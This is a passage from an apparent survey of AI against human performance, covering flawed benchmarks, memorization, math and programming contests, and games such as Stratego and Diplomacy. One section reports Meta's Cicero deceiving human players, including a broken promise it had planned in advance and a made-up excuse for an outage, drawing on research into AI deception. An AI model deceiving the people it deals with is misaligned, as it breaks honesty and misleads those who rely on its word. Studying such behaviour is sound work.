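Whether AI has reached human level on ARC-AGI-2 depends on the baseline. The best systems score well above the 62% success rate of individual human attempts but below the near-100% that participants achieved collectively. Even the comparison with individual attempts is approximate, because *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) indicates that people worked on candidate tasks, some of which may not have entered the final test. Margondai and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable human advantages, based on results through the end of 2025, but the February scores have made that judgment out of date. The benchmark's successor,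 ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with games.

### Invalid questions

Some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for them with a method from the study of human exams. They assumed that a benchmark measures one underlying ability, as developers implicitly do when they report a single average. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is then

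P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is one half. A higher θ raises the chance on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. A question that strong models miss and weak models answer "correctly" breaks this pattern, and the answer key is a natural suspect. The method can also flag a sound question that happens to need a different skill.

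Truong and colleagues used this pattern to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and people with relevant knowledge reviewed them. The rates of 2% to 42% in the *AI Index* appear to be these reviewers' counts out of 50, printed as percentages. Truong and colleagues give the highest share as 84%, which is 42 of 50. Several of the other figures, such as 23 and 31, could not be percentages of 50 questions at all. Dividing the counts by the length of each test gives the smallest share of it that can be invalid:

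| Benchmark | Questions | Invalid among the 50 reviewed | Minimum share of whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 997 | 42 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five mixed subjects | 565 | 31 | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 4.6% |
| MedQA | 998 | 23 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 5,693 | 9 | 0.2% |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 252 | 6 | 2.4% |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | 261 | 6 | 2.3% |
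| MMLU High School Math | 271 | 2 | 0.7% |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

The true shares are higher, because nobody reviewed the remaining questions. An earlier set of labels marks 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions (8.8%) as invalid.

The faults vary. Some MedQA questions refer to an image that is missing. An MMLU question about what is "second most common" doesn't specify where or when, and in other cases someone removed the right answer when cutting the options from five to four. In ThaiExam, software that converted scanned pages into text misread the Thai numeral seven as a three.

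Many of the GSM8K faults were in the marking program. One question asks for the total price of popsicles and ice cream bars, and the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid, about 28 of them because of marking problems like this. Such errors can badly distort rankings. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards.

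### How errors cap a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them, or 5%. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, because those 50 answers are marked wrong. A higher score is a bad sign, because it requires matching some of the key's wrong answers, whether by luck, by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or by having memorized it. A model that scores 98% must have matched at least 30 of the 50.

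Faulty questions also hide differences between models that score just below the cap. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them faulty. Model A scores 94% and model B 92%, and neither gives the wrong answers that the key marks as correct. Their published error rates, 6% and 8%, look similar, but B made three times as many mistakes as A on the 950 sound questions (30 compared with 10).

Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. If a perfect system were marked wrong on all of them, it would score 93.5%, only 3.7 points above the estimated expert score. Ranking models by small differences in that range makes little sense.

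### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to raise the share of faulty ones in the test. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. As a hypothetical example, if 3% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had wrong keys and nearly all of these passed, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%.

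FutureHouse, a research organization, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse has released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

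In their own check, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Some of the disputed answers may still be correct, since the second expert may be wrong. FutureHouse's higher figure relied partly on AI analysis. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of the test, separates faults in the question, the answer and the written solution. For example, a question may leave out an assumption, or a newer theoretical result may have made it invalid.

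If all the disputed answers are wrong, the maximum score on the whole test is about 85%. The 38.3% reached in 2025 is far below that, so the errors do not undermine the 30-point rise. They will matter much more as scores approach that maximum.

### Evidence of memorization

Wrong answer keys mostly make a good model look worse than it is, but memorization has the opposite effect. Some of the clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs with known fixes. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which models saw only the description of a bug, without the code, and had to name the file that contained it. They succeeded far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects. The models most likely remembered the projects, and perhaps the fixes too.

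Another way to test whether a model is relying on memory is to disguise a familiar problem. PlanBench consists of planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order or moving packages between places. Stanford HAI reports results for two versions, one with ordinary descriptions and one with the same logic but scrambled names. Across eight kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 in the ordinary version and 152 in the scrambled one. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves, solved 204 in both.

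GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer puzzles when scrambling removed any help it got from the words. If it had simply been recalling solutions, it would have failed nearly all the scrambled puzzles. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may show a smaller drop.

### Which results hold up

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of competent systems, so they cannot easily lead to a false claim that AI has passed experts. Memorized answers can inflate scores and lead to such a claim, so Margondai and colleagues put most weight on results where an outside body did the grading, the questions were new, or someone audited the test.

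Of these question sets, GPQA Diamond provides the strongest evidence that AI has reached expert level. Epoch AI audited its questions and found the large majority valid, and the best models' lead over the expert score has roughly doubled since o3. Its main weakness is that the questions have been available since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result, because models also got near-perfect scores on Japan's newly written 2026 entrance exams, although those exams are easier.

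The result on MMLU is less certain. The expert figure is partly a guess, the cap on scores is close to it, and most of the questions came from public websites. The scores show that models know far more across MMLU's subjects than the untrained people who scored 34.5%, but not that they beat specialists in each subject.

The organizers of ARC-AGI-2 do not publish the tasks used for its leaderboard, which makes memorization less likely. The evidence from this benchmark supports the claim that AI beats the average human attempt. Humanity's Last Exam has no human score to compare with, so claims that models have reached "human level" on it have no clear meaning.

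### Simple tasks on which models trailed people

AI models have scored high on doctoral-level questions while failing tasks that most adults find trivial. GAIA, a 2023 question set, asks conceptually simple questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding a fact online and combining it with another. People scored 92%, while GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%. Margondai and colleagues note that agents have since closed much of that gap.

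AI's difficulty with reading analog clocks proved harder to fix. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. People read about 90% of the valid clocks correctly. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, got 50.6%, and the other 14 models in Stanford HAI's chart scored between 9% and 39%. When people were wrong, they were typically off by three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

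An error of that size suggests that a model has mixed up the hour and minute hands. Researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images, and the models improved on familiar styles but not on photographs of real clocks or on dials with distorted shapes or thinner hands. Once a model confused the two hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed. The researchers concluded that the difficulty comes more from combining several visual cues in one image than from a shortage of clock pictures.

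## Mathematics and programming competitions

Like national entrance exams, competitions use new problems every year, which largely prevents contamination. They also set a time limit and rank hundreds of strong contestants on the same problems, so a model's score can be compared with human results that its developer did not choose. The evidence is strongest when the model works within the contestants' limits and the contest's own judges mark its answers, but few AI results fully meet both conditions.

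### MATH and the AIME

Early research used old contest problems. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, each with a short final answer. The best model got 6.9% right. On a small sample, a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 90%, and a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got 40%. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95%.

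Developers then turned to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPT-4o scored 12% on the 2024 exam and o1 scored 74%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the 2025 exam.

Contests that require proofs are harder for models, because a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven newly released competitions. Overall, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the top 1% of human participants. However, the models scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO proofs.

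### Searching for a formal proof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof makes its proofs reliable by writing them in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving as something like a single-player game. The position consists of the known facts and the goals that still need proof. A move is a "tactic", a short command that changes the position, for example by splitting one goal into two. The player loses a point for each move, which encourages short proofs, and the game ends when Lean accepts the proof or the system reaches its computing limit.

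A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. At each position, the search follows the tactic with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

P(a) is based on the probability the network gave tactic a. N counts how often the search has tried any tactic from this position, n(a) counts how often it has tried this one, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Q(a) equals γ^(k−1), where k is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1, so tactics that seem to lead to a short proof get a higher value. The search starts with the tactics the network rated most probable. Each time it tries one, n(a) rises and the second term shrinks, so it moves on to less-tried tactics unless the current one seems close to a proof. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, all of them need proofs, and the search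 prioritizes the part that seems hardest.

DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network to predict code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had translated into Lean, so a language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them. The reinforcement learning used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

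If AlphaProof's search doesn't solve a problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases and generalizations. AlphaProof trains on these while it keeps trying the original.

### Writing proofs in ordinary language

General-purpose reasoning models read problems as contestants do, without translation, and write their proofs in prose. Repeated attempts help most where the answer is short. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000.

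Two correct proofs of the same result may look quite different, so a model can't choose between proofs by counting votes. It has to judge its drafts or combine them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes "parallel thinking", in which Google's model explores several solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Google also trained the model on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general tips for IMO problems. No program checks such a proof line by line, so a plausible false step can slip through, and someone has to mark the result.

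### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO gives pre-university students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points. About half the contestants win medals, and about 8% win gold.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Human scores | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Gold from 29 points, reached by 58 of 609 | Two mathematicians appointed as judges |
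| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Gold from 35; five contestants scored 42 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 35 | Same | Former medalists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Gold from 29; seven of 666 scored 42 | IMO organizers, according to RedNote |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Same | AI models and human experts, for Anthropic |

Experts translated five of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Some problems require contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. A Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers for each of these, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to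 refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates on problem 1 and 98% on problem 2, but only 7% on problem 6.

AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved. One of them was problem 6, the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. On past IMO problems, it proved 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra but only 20% in combinatorics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, judged the solutions and gave full marks for every solved problem.

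The experts' translation probably did not decide the outcome, because Hubert and colleagues' automatic translator also successfully translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved. The days of computing were a much bigger departure from contest conditions.

By 2025 Google's model worked from the official problem text and finished within the contestants' time limit. Google's and OpenAI's models both got full marks on the first five problems and missed the sixth. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not enter officially, and MWN Lifestyle says that former medalists reviewed its proofs.

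Google's certification was also less formal than a student's. The IMO's president confirmed the 35 points, and Luong and Lockhart write that coordinators, who mark the contest, used the same criteria as for students. But *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes AI company representatives asking coordinators at the closing party to assess proofs on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussion among several coordinators. sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, therefore calls claims of "official" grading misrepresentations at best. These objections are about procedure, and other mathematicians can check the proofs because Google published them.

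The gold medals also made progress since 2024 look larger than it was. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, already publicly available, had solved one medium-difficulty problem from the same exam and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones. The experimental models failed the only very hard problem, so Epoch AI could not conclude that language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

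At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei announced perfect scores. RedNote's model was the lightest of a family of three, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that the companies had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said it allowed no human intervention and sent its solutions to the organizers for grading.

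Anthropic itself tested Claude Opus 5 on the same paper, without tools. The model wrote four independent proofs for each problem. A panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, unanimously accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks.

### Programming contests and the Putnam

Programming contests are easier to mark because a computer can run each submitted program on hidden tests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets school students six problems over two days. In 2024 a version of o1 wrote thousands of candidate programs per problem and chose 50 to submit, the limit for contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human ranking. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold threshold. A later model, o3, reached gold level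 on the same problems with only 50 submissions per problem. In 2025 OpenAI entered the IOI's online track for AI and scored 533 points, more than all but five of the 330 human contestants.

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students have five hours to solve a set of problems on one shared computer. In September 2025, the best of 139 teams solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's models solved all 12, which would have placed first. The contest's own judging system checked their programs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no student team solved, and would have placed second among the student teams.

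The Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has 12 proof problems worth ten points each. Many good students score close to zero. AlphaProof proved 56% of 189 problems from past exams, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year by then, so this is weaker evidence than a live result. In December 2025 the startup Axiom Math tried that year's exam on the day it was held. Its system found Lean proofs for eight problems within the exam's hours and for the other four over the following days.

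### FrontierMath

FrontierMath goes beyond contest mathematics, but its problems still have definite answers that a program can check. Its organizer, Epoch AI, divides the problems into four tiers. Tiers 1–3 range from advanced undergraduate work to early research. Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition to measure how well people do on the lower tiers. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams for four and a half hours on 23 problems, with access to the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and about 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%. This suggests that the model was ahead of a typical team, but the result is a poor measure of what people can do, because specialists with several days would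 probably have solved many more.

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026. Epoch AI released a revised version in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. That corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The problems differ somewhat from those of 2025, but the revision is too small to explain the rise from 5%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. No group of people has taken the whole of Tier 4, so there is no human baseline.

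OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems, which raises the question of contamination. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on those Epoch AI withheld. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the shared problems and 42% on the withheld ones. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the shared problems and 55% on the withheld ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the comparison gives no clear sign that access helped, though with so few problems it could miss a moderate effect.

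### Computing budgets, repeated attempts and graders

A time limit constrains a person much more than a company that can run thousands of chips in parallel. AlphaProof proved 33% of past non-geometry IMO problems with two chip-minutes per problem and 58% with 500 chip-days, which is 360,000 times as much compute. In 2025 the IMO's president said that the organization could not validate how much compute the companies had used or whether people had helped, according to The Sizzle. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI and contestants for similar reasons.

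The cost objection is much weaker for 2026. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on that year's IMO paper for $3.23. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one more than the gold threshold, for 12 cents. The median contestant scored 16. The AI scores are each model's best, so a typical attempt may have scored lower.

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable model look strong. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of problems at least once in 32 runs. Someone without the answer key would still have to work out which run was right. But on the 2026 IMO, all 24 of Claude Opus 5's proofs were accepted, so selecting the best attempts cannot explain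 its score. One proof came from a rerun at lower effort, after the first attempt exceeded the output limit.

Laboratories can also choose not to announce poor contest results. Companies that mark their own models' answers have a further conflict of interest, and unofficial marks can vary. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 42 on the 2026 IMO paper in an American investor's private test, while Cline's best score for it was 35. Lean proofs avoid most of this uncertainty if the formal statement matches the original problem. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the startup Harmonic published such proofs for five of the six problems in 2025.

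These objections mainly affect the exact ranks, particularly in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 IMO scores come from several companies and include marks that human experts gave to proofs. Together they are strong evidence that leading models can match the best contestants on this kind of mathematics.

### Open problems

In 2026 AI systems also began to prove results that no person had proved. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that each solution cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Tests with a fixed list of problems show how many attempts fail. In the second round of First Proof, a test built from research problems, the best system solved six or seven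 of ten, and some wrong answers cost almost $1,000, according to Scientific American. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that people still did better, although the test did not include the laboratories' internal models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used 68 of the 652 problems still open in a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for interest and difficulty. It required a Lean proof or disproof and allowed $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

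## Board and card games of strategy

Strategy games differ from exams because opponents respond to a player's moves, so the player has to plan for what they will do. By 2020, specialized systems had already beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Researchers then turned to games with far more hidden information and to games that require negotiation. Later, they began testing general-purpose models on the older games.

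### MuZero

Earlier systems needed the rules of a game in order to look ahead. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, or reinforcement learning against copies of itself, used a simulated board to see where each move led. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulated board with a model that the system learns for itself.

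MuZero's first network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second network takes that list and a possible move, and outputs a new list representing the position after the move. A third network reads any of these lists and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. By applying the second network repeatedly, MuZero can look several moves ahead without playing them out on a board. It runs 800 of these simulations per move and favors the moves that the search tried most often.

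In training, MuZero predicts five moves ahead. The training program then adjusts the networks so that the predicted moves match those the search favored and the predicted winner matches the actual result. The lists of numbers only have to contain what these predictions need, and don't have to describe a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It trained with about a tenth of a second of thinking time per move, yet its learned model of Go worked as well as the true rules in searches of up to ten seconds. The same method set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games. However, MuZero still had to practice on a simulator that applied the real rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that it does not directly address games like poker, in which players hide information from each other.

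### Why hidden information is harder

In chess, a player can choose the move that leads to the best position. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on how the opponent interprets it, which depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards. Opponents soon stop calling a player who bets only with strong cards. Good players therefore mix their choices, sometimes betting with weak cards.

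The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. A small invented game shows how it works. Ann and Ben each put $1 into a pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only she sees it. With a strong card she always bets another $1. With a weak card she either bluffs, by betting $1, or gives up the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold or add $1 to call, and if he calls, Ann wins with a strong card and loses with a weak one. Her average gain per deal is:

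| | Ben always calls | Ben always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always bluffs with a weak card | $0 | $1 |
| Ann never bluffs | $0.50 | $0 |

For instance, if Ann never bluffs and Ben always calls, she wins $2 with a strong card and loses $1 with a weak one, so she gains 50 cents on average.

Now suppose Ann bluffs with a fraction p of her weak cards. She averages 0.5 × (1 − p) dollars if Ben always calls and p dollars if he always folds. These are equal when p is one third, so she then averages about 33 cents per deal whatever Ben does. By the same reasoning, Ben can hold her to 33 cents by calling two thirds of the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. If Ben knew Ann always bluffed, he would always call, and if he knew she never bluffed, he would always fold. In both cases she would average nothing.

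An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the best possible opponent, but it does not take full advantage of a poor one. If Ben always folds, Ann's equilibrium strategy earns her only 33 cents, while always bluffing would earn her $1.

Simple self-play often fails to find the equilibrium. In poker, for example, if one player bluffs more, the opponent learns to call more. The first player then bluffs less, the opponent starts folding again, and the cycle repeats. Poker systems solved this with methods that track every hand an opponent might hold. This is practical in Texas hold'em, which has only 1,326 possible private hands, but such methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows.

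### Stratego and DeepNash

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each of two players secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a 10-by-10 board, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The players then take turns moving a piece, trying to capture the other side's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and usually the higher rank wins. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts the size of the game tree, which branches at every possible move, at about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10¹⁶⁴ for poker.

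Their system, DeepNash, does not search ahead at all. It relies on a learning rule that stops self-play from going round in circles. The rule changes the payoff from r to

r − η ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η ln(σ(b)/σ_ref(b))

Here π(a) is how often the player currently chooses action a, and π_ref(a) is how often a fixed reference strategy would choose it. The last term is the same quantity for the opponent's action b. The number η sets the size of the adjustment. Choosing an action more often than the reference does lowers the player's reward and raises the opponent's by the same amount.

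DeepNash then makes each action more likely if it earns more than the player's average, and less likely if it earns less. With the adjusted payoffs, this process provably settles at a single point. That point is still biased toward the reference strategy, so it becomes the new reference, and the process starts again. Applied to Ann and Ben's game with η = 0.2, and an arbitrary starting point, the rule gives:

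| Round | Ann bluffs | Ben calls |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 89% |
| 2 | 28% | 85% |
| 3 | 22% | 71% |
| 4 | 28% | 62% |
| 5 | 34% | 63% |
| 6 | 35% | 66% |
| 7 | 34% | 67% |

The swings shrink, and the players end up close to the equilibrium of one third and two thirds. Stratego has too many situations to list, so DeepNash uses a neural network to approximate the strategy. It also removes very unlikely moves, which are mostly mistakes.

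DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against strong players on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and won 42 of them (84%). This placed it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It had learned to bluff without human examples. In one game it chased a high-ranking piece with a low-ranking scout, as if the scout were its strongest piece. The opponent sent a spy, the one piece that can capture the strongest piece by attacking it, and lost the spy to the scout.

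Third place on Gravon is clearly expert level, but DeepNash had not shown that it could beat the very best players.

### Beating the best Stratego player

That result came in 2025, when Ataraxos, a system built by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player in history. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025).

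Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learns by self-play with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. The penalty and the size of each learning step both start large and shrink during training, which allows fast early progress without the cycling. A second network learns from the self-play games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces.

That second network lets Ataraxos look ahead. Before each move, it generates many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves on them for up to 40 moves, and evaluates the resulting positions. It then shifts its probabilities toward the better moves and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

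The match conditions favored Niemeijer in some ways. The games were spread over three weeks, he could study Ataraxos between them, and he knew it would not adapt to him. He was also paid for each win and draw. A match against one opponent is limited evidence of superhuman play, but Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

Training cost a few thousand dollars. The main run used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, and the network that guesses hidden pieces was trained on four of them for four days. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main run cost about a five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's training and used a thirtieth as many self-play games. The improvement since 2022 therefore came from a better learning method, the addition of search, and a simulator fast enough to process millions of moves per second, rather than from more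 compute.

### Mahjong and other games with hidden information

In Japanese mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles to complete a winning hand, and at a typical decision more than 10⁴⁸ arrangements of the unseen tiles are possible. In *Suphx*, Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) trained a system on games by top players and then improved it by self-play. For part of the training the system could see every tile, and they gradually removed this information. Because a sensible player may give up one round to protect an overall lead, they also trained a second network to predict the final result from each round. Suphx played 5,760 games on Tenhou, a popular mahjong site, and reached a higher rank than 99.99% of its ranked players. Its long-run level was 8.74 on the site's scale, against 7.46 for the combined games of people who had reached the same top rank. Those people usually played in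 a different room, closed to AI systems, so the comparison may understate their ability.

AI systems have since beaten top players at other games, often with little computing power. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a system that won 16–4 against the top-ranked player of *Fog of War* chess, a variant that hides most of the opponent's pieces. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a system, trained in seven days on four chips, that beat the two strongest players of an online strategy game 189–67 and 32–18.

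### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation to strategy. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They talk privately in pairs, then submit their moves at the same time. Players need each other's support to advance, but no promise is binding.

Self-play alone does not work well in Diplomacy, because copies of a system can settle on habits that suit each other but that human allies find strange. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe an earlier self-play system that was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly with several human players. Their system, Meta's Cicero (2022), therefore also learned from people. The researchers had records of about 125,000 online games, including 12.9 million messages.

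Cicero begins each plan by predicting what the other players will do. A network trained on human games estimates how likely each action is, given the board and the conversation so far. Cicero then adjusts these estimates, because people also tend to do what benefits them:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability from human games, Q(a) is the action's expected value to that player, and λ sets how much weight human habit gets. ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose people keep a promise 80% of the time, breaking it would gain the player 0.1 points, and λ is 0.1. The odds of breaking the promise rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e, or about 0.68, so the predicted chance rises from 20% to about 40%.

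Cicero next chooses the action with the highest expected value for itself given these predictions, with a slight preference for actions a person would take. It also picks an action for its conversation partner that would help Cicero and that the partner might plausibly accept. These two actions form an "intent", which a language model uses to write the message. The researchers trained this model on messages from the human games, each labeled with the moves it implied. If the intent is to move into Bulgaria with Austria's help, for example, the message might ask Austria for support there. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Cicero repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message.

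Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league whose players did not know that one of their opponents was an AI system. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. Negotiation rounds lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that longer games would be harder. Ranking high in this league is also a weaker result than beating the best player in the world.

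### Did Cicero lie, and did talking help it win?

Meta described Cicero as largely honest, and one of its researchers said Cicero would never intentionally betray an ally. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports clear counterexamples from the game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there. It had planned the attack before making the promise, so a later change of plan cannot explain the deception. In another game it explained a ten-minute outage by telling a player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

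These examples show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games, using software that compared what players said they would do with their actual moves. The software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so the exact rates are unreliable, but they give no sign that Cicero lied more than human players. People still marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, perhaps because they knew that an AI system was playing.

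Cicero was less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a human player had not planned, the player adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people.

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Comparing results by country is more informative. Cicero finished with more territory on average than people did with each of the seven powers, though its lead was small for Italy and large for Austria.

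Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games played only by copies of Cicero, some of which could not send messages. Playing France instead of an average power added 2.8 supply centers, the territories that decide the game. The most useful form of communication added only about 0.2, too small an effect to distinguish from zero. The result suggests that Cicero won mainly through good tactics, though copies of Cicero may gain less from talking to each other than to people.

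### General-purpose models at chess

All of these systems were built for one game or trained separately for each. General-purpose models can attempt any game described in text, but so far they have played much worse.

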